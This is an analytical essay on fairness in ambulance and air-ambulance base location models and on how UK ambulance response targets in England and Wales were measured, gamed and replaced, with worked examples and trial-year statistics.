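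An argument by the philosopher John Rawls, summarized in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020), supports the same conclusion. Rawls argues that people should choose a policy behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. A rational person would then accept being the worst off only if every other policy would have left her even worse off. Someone in the rural district could reject a 20.8-minute wait on these grounds, because there is a plan under which nobody waits more than 12 minutes on average.

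The argument depends on how much risk a rational person would take. Ten of every eleven patients in the example live in the town. Somebody who knew that, but not her own address, would have a 12% risk of dying from the wait under equal access and about 10.3% under the other plan. She might well choose the lower risk. Rawls also meant his principle for designing basic social institutions. Chen and Hooker think it extends to other decisions, but they would give priority to the neediest only up to some limit on how much everyone else loses.

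Jagtenberg disputes that equal outcomes are fair, because serving remote people takes far more resources. A region with a thinly populated edge can't have both equal spending per resident and equal response times, although each is a way of treating people equally.

### The worst-off criterion and the Gini coefficient

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum started from the premise that each patient should have equal access to fast and qualified help. Their working paper, *Fairness and Efficiency*, points out that models built to maximize coverage serve city centers better than suburbs. The researchers added two fairness criteria to such models.

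The first is the worst-off criterion, which follows Rawls. If uᵢ is the coverage of area i, the model is:

maximize W, subject to uᵢ ≥ W for every i

This is the same idea as the p-center problem, with coverage in place of response time. The second criterion is the Gini coefficient, which Chen and Hooker define for n areas as:

G = Σ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (n × Σᵢ uᵢ), where the first sum runs over every pair of areas

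Suppose three equally large areas have coverage of 90%, 80% and 40%. The differences between pairs are 10, 50 and 40 points, so G is 100 / (3 × 210), or about 0.16. If the planner moves an ambulance and coverage becomes 80%, 75% and 50%, G falls to about 0.10 and W rises from 40% to 50%. Average coverage falls from 70% to about 68%.

The two criteria can also give different results. Like an envy score, G can improve when nobody gains. If the first area's coverage drops from 90% to 80%, G falls to 0.13, while W stays at 40%. Chen and Hooker's main objection to measures like the Gini coefficient is that they give no particular priority to people with little. Evening out service between two comfortable suburbs can improve such a measure as much as improving service in a neglected one.

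The worst-off criterion has the opposite fault, because only the worst-off affect the score. If no plan can reach one village, every plan scores zero, so the score can't distinguish good plans from bad ones. The usual fix is to improve the worst-off first, then the second worst-off without harming the worst-off, and so on.

To combine fairness with coverage, the Bochum team used the ε-constraint method, which fixes a minimum for one goal while maximizing the other:

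maximize Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ, subject to uᵢ ≥ ε for every i

Here aᵢ is the area's share of demand. In the Gini version, the constraint is an upper limit on G. The modeler tightens ε step by step, as Chanta did in Hanover, to trace the Pareto frontier. Officials must still choose ε, but they can state it in plain language, for example as a promise that no district's coverage will fall below 50%.

The team applied both criteria to a German ambulance service and found that it could improve fairness greatly by giving up a small amount of coverage. They concluded that the two goals conflict less than people generally assume, especially in a metropolitan region. The journal version, *Fairness or efficiency*, uses the same criteria and method. The type of region matters because a badly covered suburb is usually a short drive from well-covered districts, so moving one ambulance can help it a lot without leaving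 other areas poorly covered. In Hanover's open countryside, the strictest protection for rural zones required a far greater sacrifice.

These approaches all rely on a single time limit. In *Multi-Criteria Ambulance Location Problem*, another German team, Münch, Leithäuser and colleagues, maximizes the population reached within several time limits at once. The team, which includes the medical director of an ambulance authority, asks in the subtitle whether it is "better to treat some fast, or more in time".

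### Iceland: counting the people beyond the limit

Iceland has about 376,000 residents, most of them in the southwest. Its Coast Guard helicopters fly from Reykjavík and rarely respond to emergencies in the north and east. The country has no official response-time standard for air ambulances. In *Locating helicopter ambulance bases in Iceland*, Gunnarsson, Björnsdóttir and colleagues (2023) compared 21 airports and airstrips to find the best sites for one, two or three helicopter bases. They used the locations of 45,394 highest-priority incidents between December 2015 and August 2022, allowed 15 minutes to get airborne and assumed a speed of 220 kilometers an hour.

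They compared Church and ReVelle's maximal coverage model with a "fringe sensitive" model that also takes account of the people it fails to cover. In outline, the second one is:

maximize 1 × (incidents within the threshold) − 1,000 × (total response time of incidents beyond it)

The team chose weights of 1 and 1,000 to emphasize fairness. The 1,000 is hard to interpret because it converts minutes into incidents, a complaint Chen and Hooker make about weighted sums in general. With a weight that large, the first term hardly matters, but coverage still matters through the second. If the threshold is 60 minutes, an incident 61 minutes away adds 61 minutes to the penalty, and bringing it one minute closer removes all 61. The model sums minutes over all uncovered incidents, so a town beyond the limit still outweighs a farm. This criterion differs from both German ones, although all three are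 called fairness.

The team tried 18 combinations of threshold, number of bases and whether the Reykjavík base had to stay. The two models gave different sites in seven of them. With a 45-minute threshold and one base that could go anywhere, the coverage model put it at Reykjavík Airport, and the fringe-sensitive model put it farther east, at Flúðir. With two bases, the coverage model put the second at Sauðárkrókur in the north, which left almost the whole east of the country without cover. The fringe-sensitive model put it at Grímsstaðir, much closer to people in the east.

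For two bases and a 60-minute threshold, which the team considers the likely scenario, the models agreed on Húsafell and Grímsstaðir, which would together cover 97% of incidents. But Grímsstaðir is a farm settlement with a very harsh climate and no services nearby, and the team is almost certain that the Reykjavík base will stay where it is. The realistic options are therefore to add a base at Akureyri, for 94.2% coverage, or at Egilsstaðir, for 88.5%. Akureyri is a town of 20,000 with a hospital, but Egilsstaðir would be better for the east, where advanced emergency care is scarce.

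Gunnarsson and colleagues recommend Reykjavík plus "Akureyri or Egilsstaðir" and call the result efficient and fair. But they leave open the choice between Akureyri and Egilsstaðir, where efficiency and fairness conflict. Choosing Egilsstaðir over Akureyri would put about 2,600 more of the recorded incidents out of reach, or roughly 330 a year. Few of those would have been helicopter flights, though, since helicopters answered only 195 of the 45,394 recorded incidents.

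Nearly 59% of the incidents happened within ten kilometers of the national hospital in Reykjavík, where a doctor in a car may well arrive before a helicopter. Counting them gives the capital a lot of weight in a decision about a service it seldom needs. When the team reran the models without these incidents, the best sites for one or two bases didn't change.

### Multiplying service levels

Jagtenberg proposes a compromise between the total and the worst-off, which economists call the Nash or Bernoulli-Nash objective. It multiplies people's service levels instead of adding them:

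maximize Πᵢ uᵢ^aᵢ, which gives the same plan as: maximize Σᵢ aᵢ log uᵢ

Π means "multiply over all points i", and aᵢ is the share of people at point i. For two places of equal size, doubling a 10% chance of timely help counts as much as doubling a 40% chance. If every resident makes one call, the product reflects the chance that every ambulance arrives on time.

Jagtenberg gives the example of two villages joined by a road, with one ambulance that can park anywhere along it. Service falls in proportion to the distance from the ambulance. If 90% of the people live in the first village, total service is highest when the ambulance parks there. Under the worst-off criterion, it parks halfway. Under the Nash objective, it parks a tenth of the way along the road from the larger village, so its distances to the villages are in inverse proportion to their populations.

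The formula comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, in which two parties divide a benefit and get a default outcome if they fail to agree. Jagtenberg imagines two communities deciding where to put their shared ambulances, with no ambulances as the default. Chen and Hooker warn that rational bargaining from an unfair default can end in an unfair deal.

A wider family, alpha-fairness, includes all three objectives:

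maximize Σᵢ aᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), with the Nash objective taking its place when α is 1

When α is 0 this is the plain total, and as α grows it approaches the worst-off criterion. Blanco and Gázquez (2022), in *Fairness in maximal covering location problems*, trace the family to Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on inequality. They apply it to fairness among facilities, so that no station or school serves far more people than the others. A plan that is fair in their sense might be quite unfair to residents.

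To apply the formulas to the three bases in the opening example, we need a service level, a number that goes up as service improves. One option is the number of minutes saved compared with a 30-minute wait. Base 1 is 3 minutes from Centre, so it gives Centre a service level of 27. Each score in the table is the service level that, if everybody had it, would be as good overall as the actual service levels.

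| | Service in Centre, East, Far | Total (α = 0) | Nash (α = 1) | α = 2.4 | α = 3 | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 1 | 27, 21, 10 | **22.95** | **21.85** | 19.67 | 18.60 | 10 |
| Base 2 | 23, 22, 12 | 21.10 | 20.63 | **19.74** | 19.27 | 12 |
| Base 3 | 20, 20, 18 | 19.70 | 19.69 | 19.67 | **19.66** | **18** |

The Nash objective selects Base 1, as does the plain total. Base 2 is optimal when α is between roughly 2.3 and 2.5, although no weighted sum of average and worst case could select it. Above 2.5, Base 3 is optimal.

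The value of α can be read as setting an exchange rate between different people's minutes. At Base 1, Centre's service level is 2.7 times Far's, so a minute for someone in Far is worth 2.7^α minutes for someone in Centre. That is 2.7 minutes under the Nash objective, about 11 when α is 2.4 and about 20 when α is 3. Chen and Hooker object that a planner has no basis outside the formula for deciding which rate is right. They prefer a parameter in the same units as the service. The planner chooses a margin, say five minutes, and everyone within that margin of the worst-off gets priority.

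The result also depends on the 30-minute benchmark. If service means minutes saved compared with a 21-minute wait, the Nash objective selects Base 2. With a 20-minute benchmark it selects Base 3, because Base 1 then gives Far a service level of zero, which makes the whole product zero. A planner could therefore get any of the three bases from the same "fair" objective by changing the benchmark. If service means having an ambulance within 8 minutes, all three bases score zero, because none is that close to Far.

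The Nash objective's sensitivity to zero is odd because it protects small places from having no service but does little to protect them from bad service. If a hamlet has a thousandth of the region's population, halving its chance of timely help lowers the score by 0.07%, and cutting that chance to a thousandth of its original value lowers the score by 0.7%. Cutting it to zero lowers the score by 100%.

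### Norway: helicopters for the north

Mainland Norway has 12 bases for helicopters that carry doctors, and the government aims to reach 90% of the population within 45 minutes. Jagtenberg and colleagues defined the service level as the chance that a helicopter from the nearest base arrives within that time. They assumed 5.5 minutes to take off, the same flying speed as in the Icelandic study, and a response time that varies by up to 10% either way. Under these assumptions, a helicopter always arrives in time for people within about 130 kilometers of a base and never for people more than about 163 kilometers away.

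The researchers represented the population by 428 municipalities and maximized three objectives: total service, the Nash product, and an alpha-fair objective with the parameter between 0 and 1. They first assumed that no bases existed and placed eight, the number that earlier research had found could cover 95% of the population. Maximizing total service left 13 municipalities in the far north with no chance of timely help. With the alpha-fair parameter at 0.5, 12 municipalities still had no chance, and at 0.7 only one did. Under the Nash objective, every municipality had at least some chance. The bases moved north as the parameter rose, but the article does not report how much coverage the south lost.

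A government planning from scratch would thus have to choose between the two objectives, but Norway already has its bases. One of the 12, on the west coast, is redundant at the 45-minute target, while two regions in the north have no cover. When the model could move one base, the best move was to shift the redundant base north, under both the plain total and the alpha-fair objective at 0.9. The best way to move two bases was also the same under both. Jagtenberg and colleagues think this should comfort decision makers, since the best move is the same however much they dislike inequality. The result also shows that the present layout is far from optimal under either objective. Six well-placed bases would match the alpha-fair score of the current 12.

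The objectives didn't conflict under the 45-minute target, but they conflicted again with a 30-minute limit and two new bases. Both put the first base north of Oslo. The plain total put the second in the Oslo region too, where many people would go from moderate to very good service. The alpha-fair objective put it in the north, where fewer people would go from almost no service to moderate service.

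The variation assumed in response times also affected who gets a base. When the researchers increased it, both objectives put more bases in densely populated areas. They call for better data on actual flight times in Norway. They also assumed that the nearest helicopter is always free. *The impact of concurrency conflicts on optimal location of air ambulance bases* (Røislien, van den Berg and colleagues, 2025) has since addressed calls that come in while the helicopter is already out.

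### The price of fairness

Operations researchers compare such sacrifices with a measure called the price of fairness:

price = (highest possible total − total under the fair plan) / highest possible total

In Iceland, choosing Egilsstaðir over Akureyri would reduce the number of incidents covered by about 6%. This percentage loss is a handy measure, but it depends on every choice that went into the service level. In the three-base example, moving from Base 1 to Base 3 reduces the minutes saved by 14% if they are counted against a 30-minute wait, but by only 6% if they are counted against a 60-minute wait. The average wait rises by 46% in both cases.

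Jagtenberg's dissertation provides a realistic case, again in Utrecht. The case has 16 ambulances that are each busy 75% of the time, a much heavier load than the real one. For three definitions of service, the table compares the plan that has the highest total with the plan that has the highest Nash score.

| Service level | Highest total | Total under the Nash plan | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
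| An ambulance is free within 12 minutes, with fixed driving times | 0.614 | 0.518 | 16% |
| Chance of arrival within 12 minutes, with variable driving times | 0.616 | 0.601 | 2% |
| Chance of surviving a cardiac arrest | 0.131 | 0.122 | 6% |

The 16% figure is probably so high because, with fixed driving times, a single postal code out of range makes the whole product zero, so the optimizer has to cover every postal code. With variable driving times, a remote postal code always has some small chance of being reached in time, so the optimizer can leave it poorly covered. Both figures describe the Nash objective in the same region with the same fleet, so a critic of fairness could quote the 16% and a supporter the 2%.

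*Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare* (Lodi, Olivier and colleagues, 2021) uses a related measure that divides the loss by the gap between the best and worst possible totals, so the benchmark cancels out. Choosing Base 2 loses 57% of that gap, and choosing Base 3 loses all of it because Base 3 has the worst average of the three. But adding one absurdly bad base to the list would widen the gap and make both percentages small.

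How much total coverage is lost by planning for fairness also depends on how scarce ambulances are. In Utrecht, the Nash plan and the highest-total plan were very similar once ambulances could reach about 80% of people on time. In Norway, the gap between the objectives was widest when there were few bases. Jagtenberg infers that Dutch services, which typically reached 95% of their most urgent calls within 15 minutes, would be reasonably fair even if nobody aimed for fairness. The political debate about fairness deserves more attention in the UK, where services were reaching about 75% within eight minutes.

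### Taking turns

Sometimes fairness is nearly free. Jagtenberg and Mason (2020), in *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing*, start from the fact that several plans can have almost the same total coverage and still serve different villages. A service that picks one of them for good has made an arbitrary decision about who comes last. They propose to rotate between the plans and let the Nash objective set how much time each one gets:

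maximize Πᵢ (Σ꜀ λ꜀ uᵢ꜀)^aᵢ, subject to Σ꜀ λ꜀ = 1

Here λ꜀ is the share of time the service spends in plan c, and uᵢ꜀ is the service level at point i under that plan. In the simplest case, one ambulance serves three villages and can reach only one at a time. Each village then gets the ambulance for a share of the time equal to its share of the population, whereas under the worst-off criterion each would get it a third of the time.

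An earlier version in Jagtenberg's dissertation tests the idea on Utrecht with 19 ambulances. A search through simulated plans found eleven good ones, the best of which reached 91.00% of calls on time. Rotating among four plans raised the Nash score from 0.834 to 0.853, the highest possible with these plans, and lowered on-time arrivals to 90.74%. Using just two plans, one about two-thirds of the time and the other for the rest, achieved 86% of the improvement and lowered on-time arrivals by only 0.02 percentage points.

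Lodi and colleagues proved that taking turns can't improve fairness if planners can divide the resource as finely as they like and the benefits grow in proportion to it. A health budget is roughly like that, since two towns can each have half of it this year instead of all of it every other year. Ambulances are different because they can't be divided. Lodi and colleagues also require a minimum level of efficiency in every round, since a plan that helps nobody is perfectly equal. Their ambulance model limits how much the arrangement can change from one round to the next, because a service doesn't want to move too many vehicles every day. This limit makes a fair schedule much harder to find.

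Rotation gives two villages the same chance of a good response over the year, but a patient still waits longer if the emergency falls on a day when the plan favors the other village. Whether this is fairer than a fixed plan depends on whether fairness means an equal chance beforehand or an equal result afterward. The case for an equal chance seems good here, since the totals are almost the same and somebody has to be farther away.

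Rotation also doesn't help people whom no plan can reach in time. Some Utrecht postal codes were more than 12 minutes from every base and would have made the Nash score zero, so Jagtenberg removed them before calculating it. Where the simulation generated no calls in a thinly populated postal code, the model gave that code a perfect service level of 1. Both are ordinary fixes for a formula that can't handle zeros or missing data, but they mean that the fairness score left out some of the worst-served residents and assumed perfect service for some others. Jagtenberg suggests survival as a more nuanced measure of service, because an ambulance that arrives after 12 minutes can still help.

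## The eight-minute target in England and Wales: an official objective and its replacement

Britain's eight-minute ambulance response target is older than the Dutch 15-minute norm. The Department of Health and Social Security introduced it in 1974, and all four nations of the UK made it their main measure of ambulance performance, according to the Welsh Ambulance Service's *Welsh Government Changes to the Ambulance Performance Framework* (2025). By the 2000s, services had to reach a set share of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. The share was 75% in England, and Wales later settled on 65%. England replaced the target in 2017 and Wales in 2025.

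### What an eight-minute share rewards

The score is a fraction:

on-time share = (urgent calls where the clock stops within 8 minutes) / (all urgent calls)

A planner who maximizes the share of calls reached within eight minutes is solving Church and ReVelle's maximal coverage problem with an eight-minute threshold. For a dispatcher, or software that advises one, this measure works like the count of late arrivals in the Utrecht study, because once an ambulance is going to be late, extra minutes don't affect the score.

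Ministers also set a pass mark, which the coverage model doesn't have. Suppose a service gets 10,000 urgent calls a year and reaches 64% of them on time. To pass at 65%, it must reach another 100 on time, and the easiest are those it now reaches in eight to nine minutes. Once it has passed, the target gives it no reason to improve further.

The Welsh target applied to the country as a whole, so it could be met nationally while some areas fell well short. If an extra crew could reach eight more urgent calls a month on time in Newport but only two more in rural Powys, putting it in Newport would raise the national figure more. *Beyond the Blue Lights* (2025), a briefing from the Welsh parliament's research service, Senedd Research, reports that in May 2025 ambulances reached 53.7% of the most urgent calls on time in the Aneurin Bevan health board area, which includes Newport, and 46.0% in Powys.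 Long country roads would produce some of that gap under any target, so the figures don't show that managers favored the towns, but a target measured nationally gave them little reason to close the gap.

### Better scores without faster ambulances

Church and ReVelle's model treats travel times and the number of calls as fixed. A manager has more freedom to change these figures, because staff record the times, decide which calls count as urgent, and apply the rules for starting and stopping the clock.

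In the early 2000s English managers had strong reasons to use that freedom. The government gave each ambulance service a public rating of zero to three stars, and the eight-minute target counted heavily toward it. Gwyn Bevan and Richard Hamblin compared the UK nations in *Hitting and Missing Targets by Ambulance Services for Emergency Calls* (2009). All had the 75% target, but only England tied it to star ratings, and only England met it. The other nations missed it by margins that would have been publicly rated as failure under the English system. Bevan and Hamblin argue that performance measures work when a bad result damages a service's reputation.

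Some of the English success existed only in the records, however. In 2003 inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Bevan and Christopher Hood, describes how the number of calls in an unaltered record falls unevenly as response times get longer, while a corrected record has a spike at eight minutes. The spike strongly suggests that staff had moved arrivals from the ninth minute into the eighth.

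The same inspection found that services put from under 10% to over 50% of their emergency calls in category A, the most urgent group. Illness can't vary that much between English regions, so the services must have been applying different definitions. As a result, some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases in category A.

Both methods take little effort, and neither gets help to patients any sooner. Suppose a service has 1,000 category A calls and reaches 700 on time, or 70%. If staff record 50 late arrivals as on time, the share rises to 75%. If they instead move 67 of the late calls into a lower category, the share becomes 700/933, which is also 75%.

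Other methods involved the timing of calls. In the winter of 2014–15, the ambulance service for the south-east coast of England ran an unannounced project that gave it up to ten extra minutes to reassess some urgent calls passed on by NHS 111, the health service's advice line. The delays affected up to 20,000 patients, and the regulator took action against the service.

Services could also stop the clock early without breaking any rule, because the first vehicle to arrive, even a motorcycle, stopped it. The National Audit Office's 2017 report *NHS Ambulance Services* listed the consequences. Dispatchers sent vehicles before they knew whether the patient needed one, sent several to the same address and stood down the slower ones, and used cars to stop the clock for patients who then had to wait for an ambulance. NHS England estimated that this "hidden wait" affected one in four patients who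 needed hospital treatment, or more than a million people a year.

Some of the improvement was probably real. Inspectors found corrected times in a third of services but not in the rest, and managers who feared a bad rating may well have bought more vehicles or moved them to better places. The comparison between nations shows that the ratings had an effect, but not how much of that effect reached patients.

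### England tries a mean and a 90th percentile

NHS England's replacement, the Ambulance Response Programme, changed the rules that services had been exploiting. It replaced the old categories with four new ones. Call handlers now had up to four minutes, instead of about one, to work out what was wrong before the clock started, unless the patient seemed in immediate danger of dying. They also asked a few questions at the start of each call to identify cardiac arrests. If a category 2 patient needed to go to hospital, the clock now stopped only when a vehicle that could take them arrived.

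| Category | Typical calls | Mean response | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiac arrest and other immediate threats to life | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Stroke, chest pain | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3 | Urgent problems | No standard | 2 hours |
| 4 | Less urgent problems | No standard | 3 hours |

The 90th percentile is the time within which nine out of ten responses arrive. An invented example, with ten calls to each of two services, shows why NHS England wanted both statistics. Service A's response times are 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 30 and 60 minutes. Service B's are 6, 7, 7, 9, 9, 9, 9, 10, 11 and 13 minutes.

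| | Within 8 minutes | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | 80% | 7 | 14 | 30 |
| Service B | 30% | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Service A, if its slowest call takes three hours | 80% | 7 | 26 | 30 |

Under the old target, Service A passes easily and Service B fails badly, although nobody waits longer than 13 minutes for Service B. The mean reverses that ranking. It counts every minute of every call, so a dispatcher has no reason to give up on a patient after eight minutes, and cutting a response time from 8:10 to 7:50 gains almost nothing. Its weakness, as the Dutch health minister pointed out, is that many quick trips can offset a few very slow ones. The 90th percentile limits this offsetting, but it doesn't reflect how long patients wait in the slowest tenth of calls.

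The University of Sheffield evaluated the trials before the national launch. According to NHS England, the researchers monitored more than 14 million calls and found no safety problems. They also found that services sent fewer vehicles to each incident, as should happen when dispatchers have time to find out what is wrong first. The later clock start alone makes response times look shorter, as the Dutch plan would, so times from before and after the change aren't comparable.

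NHS England's change was awkwardly similar to the south-east coast project, since both gave staff extra time that did not count against them. But NHS England announced its change, limited the extra time to a few minutes and had outsiders check for harm.

Wankhade, Murphy and Heath, academics who study the service, told a House of Lords inquiry in *Written evidence (AES0028)* that the programme had somewhat improved how England evaluates ambulance services, but that time targets still dominated and quality and outcomes deserved more weight.

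Ambulances are still slow under the new statistics. The 18-minute standard for category 2, which includes suspected strokes, has proved so hard to meet that NHS England set an easier interim goal of 30 minutes, which still applied in the financial year 2025/26. In one region, the East Midlands, the category 2 mean for that year was 38 minutes and 58 seconds, more than twice the standard, according to the West Bridgford Wire's *EMAS response times improve but miss targets, board papers show* (2026). The monthly mean was almost 50 minutes in January 2026 and had fallen to 33 by March.

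### Why Wales changed

Wales had already narrowed its target once, in October 2015, when it began piloting a model that applied the eight-minute limit only to immediately life-threatening, or "red", calls. *Clinical Model Pilot Evaluation* (Turner, 2017), a report by a consultancy working with a Sheffield researcher, assessed the pilot. Over the following years the red category grew again, to about 15% of incidents.

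Haines (2025), in *Welsh Government set to change key ambulance target*, reports that the median response time for a red call rose from 4 minutes 30 seconds before the pandemic to 8 minutes 17 seconds at the start of 2025. Ambulance services last met the 65% target in July 2020, though Senedd Research writes instead that they had not met it consistently since July 2022. In January 2025 they reached 48% of 6,073 red calls within eight minutes. Mabon ap Gwynfor, of the opposition party Plaid Cymru, called the target "largely ornamental".

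A review group of clinicians and officials recommended replacing the eight-minute target, and Jeremy Miles, the health secretary at the time, agreed. The Welsh Government's *Changes to ambulance response to focus on saving more lives* gives the main reasons. The red category treated somebody in cardiac arrest the same as somebody with breathing difficulties who could often stay at home. The review also found no evidence that the existing model led to better outcomes.

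Officials illustrated the second point with two patients. One dies although the ambulance arrives in 7 minutes and 59 seconds, which counts as a success, while the other survives although it takes 8 minutes and 1 second, which counts as a failure. The example is a good argument against a sharp threshold but a weak one against measuring time at all, because any measure of speed will sometimes fail to match an individual patient's outcome. The survival curves used in Hanover County fall steeply in the first few minutes, so speed matters even though there is nothing special about the eighth minute.

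The government also said that Ireland, Scotland and Australia had focused on outcomes and that survival had improved "as a result". That claim is hard to reconcile with the figures Miles gave the Welsh parliament. Survival after a cardiac arrest outside hospital was below 5% in Wales, compared with 9% in Scotland and 10% in England, where time targets remain the main measure. The choice of target probably explains only a small part of those differences.

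### Purple, red and the same eight minutes

The trial began on July 1, 2025. Purple calls are for patients whose heart or breathing has stopped. The new red category is for patients at high risk of that, for example from choking, severe bleeding or major trauma. For purple calls, the primary measure is now the share of patients who have a heartbeat restored and keep it until they reach hospital. Doctors call this the return of spontaneous circulation, or ROSC. The official statistics count only patients on whom somebody attempted resuscitation:

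ROSC rate = (patients with a heartbeat on arrival at hospital) / (patients with attempted resuscitation)

Time limits remain as secondary measures. For both categories the median response time should be six to eight minutes, and 90% of responses should arrive within 20 minutes. The Welsh Government's *Chief statistician's update* (2025) also lists the median times for staff to recognize a cardiac arrest, start giving CPR instructions and get a defibrillator to the patient.

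The Welsh Ambulance Service's *Ambulance Performance Framework Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) asks whether the change is "just moving the goalposts". It answers that crews now provide much more sophisticated care than in 1974, so outcomes are a better measure of their work. That is a fair defense of the primary measure, but it doesn't address the time limit. A median of eight minutes means that half the calls get a response within eight minutes, while the old target required 65%, so the new limit is easier to meet on the same calls. In May 2025, the service reached about half of red calls in time, which was well short of the old target but would have been close to meeting the new one. However, the government also added a 20-minute limit for 90% of calls.

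Wales also chose the median where England uses the mean. One extreme delay or typing error hardly changes a median. But as Service A's three-hour call shows, neither the median nor the 90th percentile changes when the slowest tenth of patients wait longer, though England's mean would rise.

Welsh dispatchers put purple and red calls in the same queue and answer them in time order, so the new objective did not become a dispatch rule. A dispatcher who wanted the highest possible ROSC rate would send every ambulance to purple calls first and let a patient with a severe allergic reaction wait. The shared queue limits how far dispatchers can pursue that rate, which is sensible because the patient with the allergic reaction may still be saved from cardiac arrest. But it seems somewhat inconsistent with the statement by Miles (2025) that the framework would "prioritise people with the most critical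 needs".

The handling of other calls changed on December 2, 2025, according to *Shifting the Response Paradigm*, a presentation by the service's director of paramedicine (Swinburn, 2026). "Orange" is for serious conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, "yellow" for patients who need more assessment, and "green" for care that staff can plan. Before a call gets one of these colors, a paramedic or nurse screens it and decides whether to send anyone. These three categories have no time target, although the service reports their response times.

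### The trial year

| | Purple calls | Heartbeat restored | Red calls | Purple and red together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 814 | 21.4% | 4,449 | 5,263 |
| September 2025 | 771 | 23.7% | 4,443 | 5,214 |
| December 2025 | 934 | 21.9% | 5,438 | 6,372 |
| June 2026 | 990 | 20.3% | 5,013 | 6,003 |

The July rate comes from BBC News' *Ambulance trial sees 814 calls in most urgent category*, and the others come from the Welsh Government's monthly statistics for September, December and June. In September 2025 Senedd Research wrote that the first month's results showed better cardiac arrest survival. That was premature, because the published figure was for restored heartbeats, not survival, and by June the rate was lower than in the first month.

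Ambulances met the time limits for purple calls in June, with a median of 7 minutes and 42 seconds. They missed both limits for red calls, with a median of 9 minutes and 32 seconds and a 90th percentile of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. The red figures were much the same in December, and in May, according to Tenby Today's *Cancer treatment, ambulance response times and two-year NHS waits all worsen*. June was unusual because a heatwave pushed 999 demand up by 31%, and the service declared a critical incident to protect its response to the sickest patients.

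Red calls wait nearly two minutes longer than purple ones, although both are in the same queue. The Welsh Ambulance Service's *Public Accountability Meeting Evidence Paper* (2026) says that analysts had found no single cause. It seemed to take longer both to assign a vehicle to a red call and to drive there, perhaps because there are so many more red calls that a free vehicle is less likely to be nearby.

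The review group had complained that the old red category was too broad, but the table shows about as many purple and red calls combined in June 2026 (6,003) as old red calls in January 2025 (6,073). The comparison is imperfect because call numbers vary with the season. If the reform was meant to leave far fewer patients competing for the fastest response, though, the totals don't show it. In August 2026 the NHS Wales Joint Commissioning Committee's *Emergency Ambulance Performance* (2026) recorded that the committee, which commissions the ambulance service, had challenged the service over red demand.

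### Is a restored heartbeat a good objective?

If the true ROSC rate were a constant 22% and crews attempted resuscitation on 300 patients a month, chance alone would move the monthly rate between about 17% and 27% in 19 months out of 20. Even with 900 patients, roughly the number of purple calls, the range would be 19% to 25%. All four rates in the table fall within that narrower range, so chance could account for both the rise in September and the fall by June. Chance affects the old target much less, moving the on-time share of 6,073 calls by only 1.3 percentage points either way.

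The service replies in its March paper that the rate matters only as a long-term trend. A year of 3,600 attempts would narrow the range to about 1.4 percentage points either way, enough to detect a change of roughly two points from one year to the next. Two points would mean about 70 more patients a year arriving at hospital with a heartbeat, so a worthwhile improvement could take two years to confirm. A manager deciding where to put an ambulance next month can't use the ROSC rate and will need a measure that shows changes sooner, most likely response times.

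Critics could also object that much of the result is outside the ambulance service's control. A passer-by who starts CPR can do more for the patient than a crew that arrives a minute sooner. Wales responded by giving the service some responsibility for passers-by. Save a Life Cymru, the national program that teaches CPR, moved into the ambulance service on the day the trial began, and Miles paid for 500 more public defibrillators. This seems right to me as policy, because an objective that rewards only faster driving gives the service no reason to put a defibrillator on a village hall. But the rate is an unfair way to judge crews, since a good CPR campaign could raise it while the ambulances got slower. Reporting each step separately helps. In June the median time was 2 minutes and 57 seconds to identify a cardiac arrest, 4 minutes and 7 seconds to begin CPR instructions, and 6 minutes and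 31 seconds for a defibrillator to arrive.

ROSC is measured on arrival at hospital, which limits how much hospitals can affect the result. This protects the ambulance service from blame for what happens in intensive care, but it also makes ROSC a surrogate for survival. If about 22% of patients arrive with a heartbeat and fewer than 5% survive, more than three-quarters of those who arrive with one die later, assuming both figures count the same patients. Hospitals also affect the time measures. In December 2022, over a third of Welsh ambulances were unavailable because their crews were waiting to hand over patients.

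Crews could game the ROSC rate by attempting resuscitation on fewer patients. Suppose they attempt it on 300 patients and restore a heartbeat in 66, a rate of 22%. If they had not attempted it on 30 patients who had no real chance, the rate would have been 66/270, or 24.4%, with no more patients saved. Withholding resuscitation may be the kindest decision for some of those 30, which makes the practice hard to police. There is no sign that Welsh crews have done this, but the English record is a reason to publish the number of attempts along with the rate.

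The rate also misses the best outcome, which is preventing the cardiac arrest. If a crew reaches a choking patient before the heart stops, there is no restored heartbeat to count. The red category is meant to prevent such arrests, and it is five times as large as the purple one. The service has measures for red patients such as pain and oxygen levels, but the government's monthly summary for June 2026 reported only their response times, so the reform put outcomes first for 2.7% of calls.

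### The patients without a target

The most serious criticism is that a measure centered on cardiac arrest can hide long waits for other patients. Before December 2025 the largest group of patients was Amber 1, which covered 201,000 incidents in a year, or 49% of the total. It had no national target, although the service planned on reaching these patients within 18 minutes. According to the service's March paper, 5% of them waited more than five hours, which would be about 10,000 people if that rate held all year. In November 2025, stroke patients reached hospital an average of 2 hours and 22 minutes after the 999 call.

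Amber calls had no target under the old system either, so the reform did not cause these waits. One argument for the change was that sending ambulances to doubtful red calls kept them from other patients. In January 2026 half of all orange calls waited 1 hour 53 minutes or longer for a response. The median has since been under an hour and a half, although this compares a winter month with spring and summer.

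Response times also exclude patients who never get a response. Nearly 10,000 Welsh patients canceled their ambulance in December 2023 and made their own way to hospital, many because the wait seemed too long. In June 2026 the five colors accounted for about 24,900 of roughly 36,600 calls. Most of the remaining third were probably callers whose problems clinicians had dealt with by phone, because a call gets a color only when someone has to be sent. According to Swinburn's figures, one team of remote clinicians was closing about 70% of its cases by phone after the first few weeks. This is the most useful part of the reform if the advice is good. Response times won't show any harm from bad advice, so somebody has to check how many of these callers ring back or end up in hospital.

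The same arithmetic can make a service look worse than it is. The service says that hospitals now release ambulances sooner and fewer patients give up waiting, so crews reach people they would previously have missed. Those people tend to have waited a long time, so including them raises the reported times.

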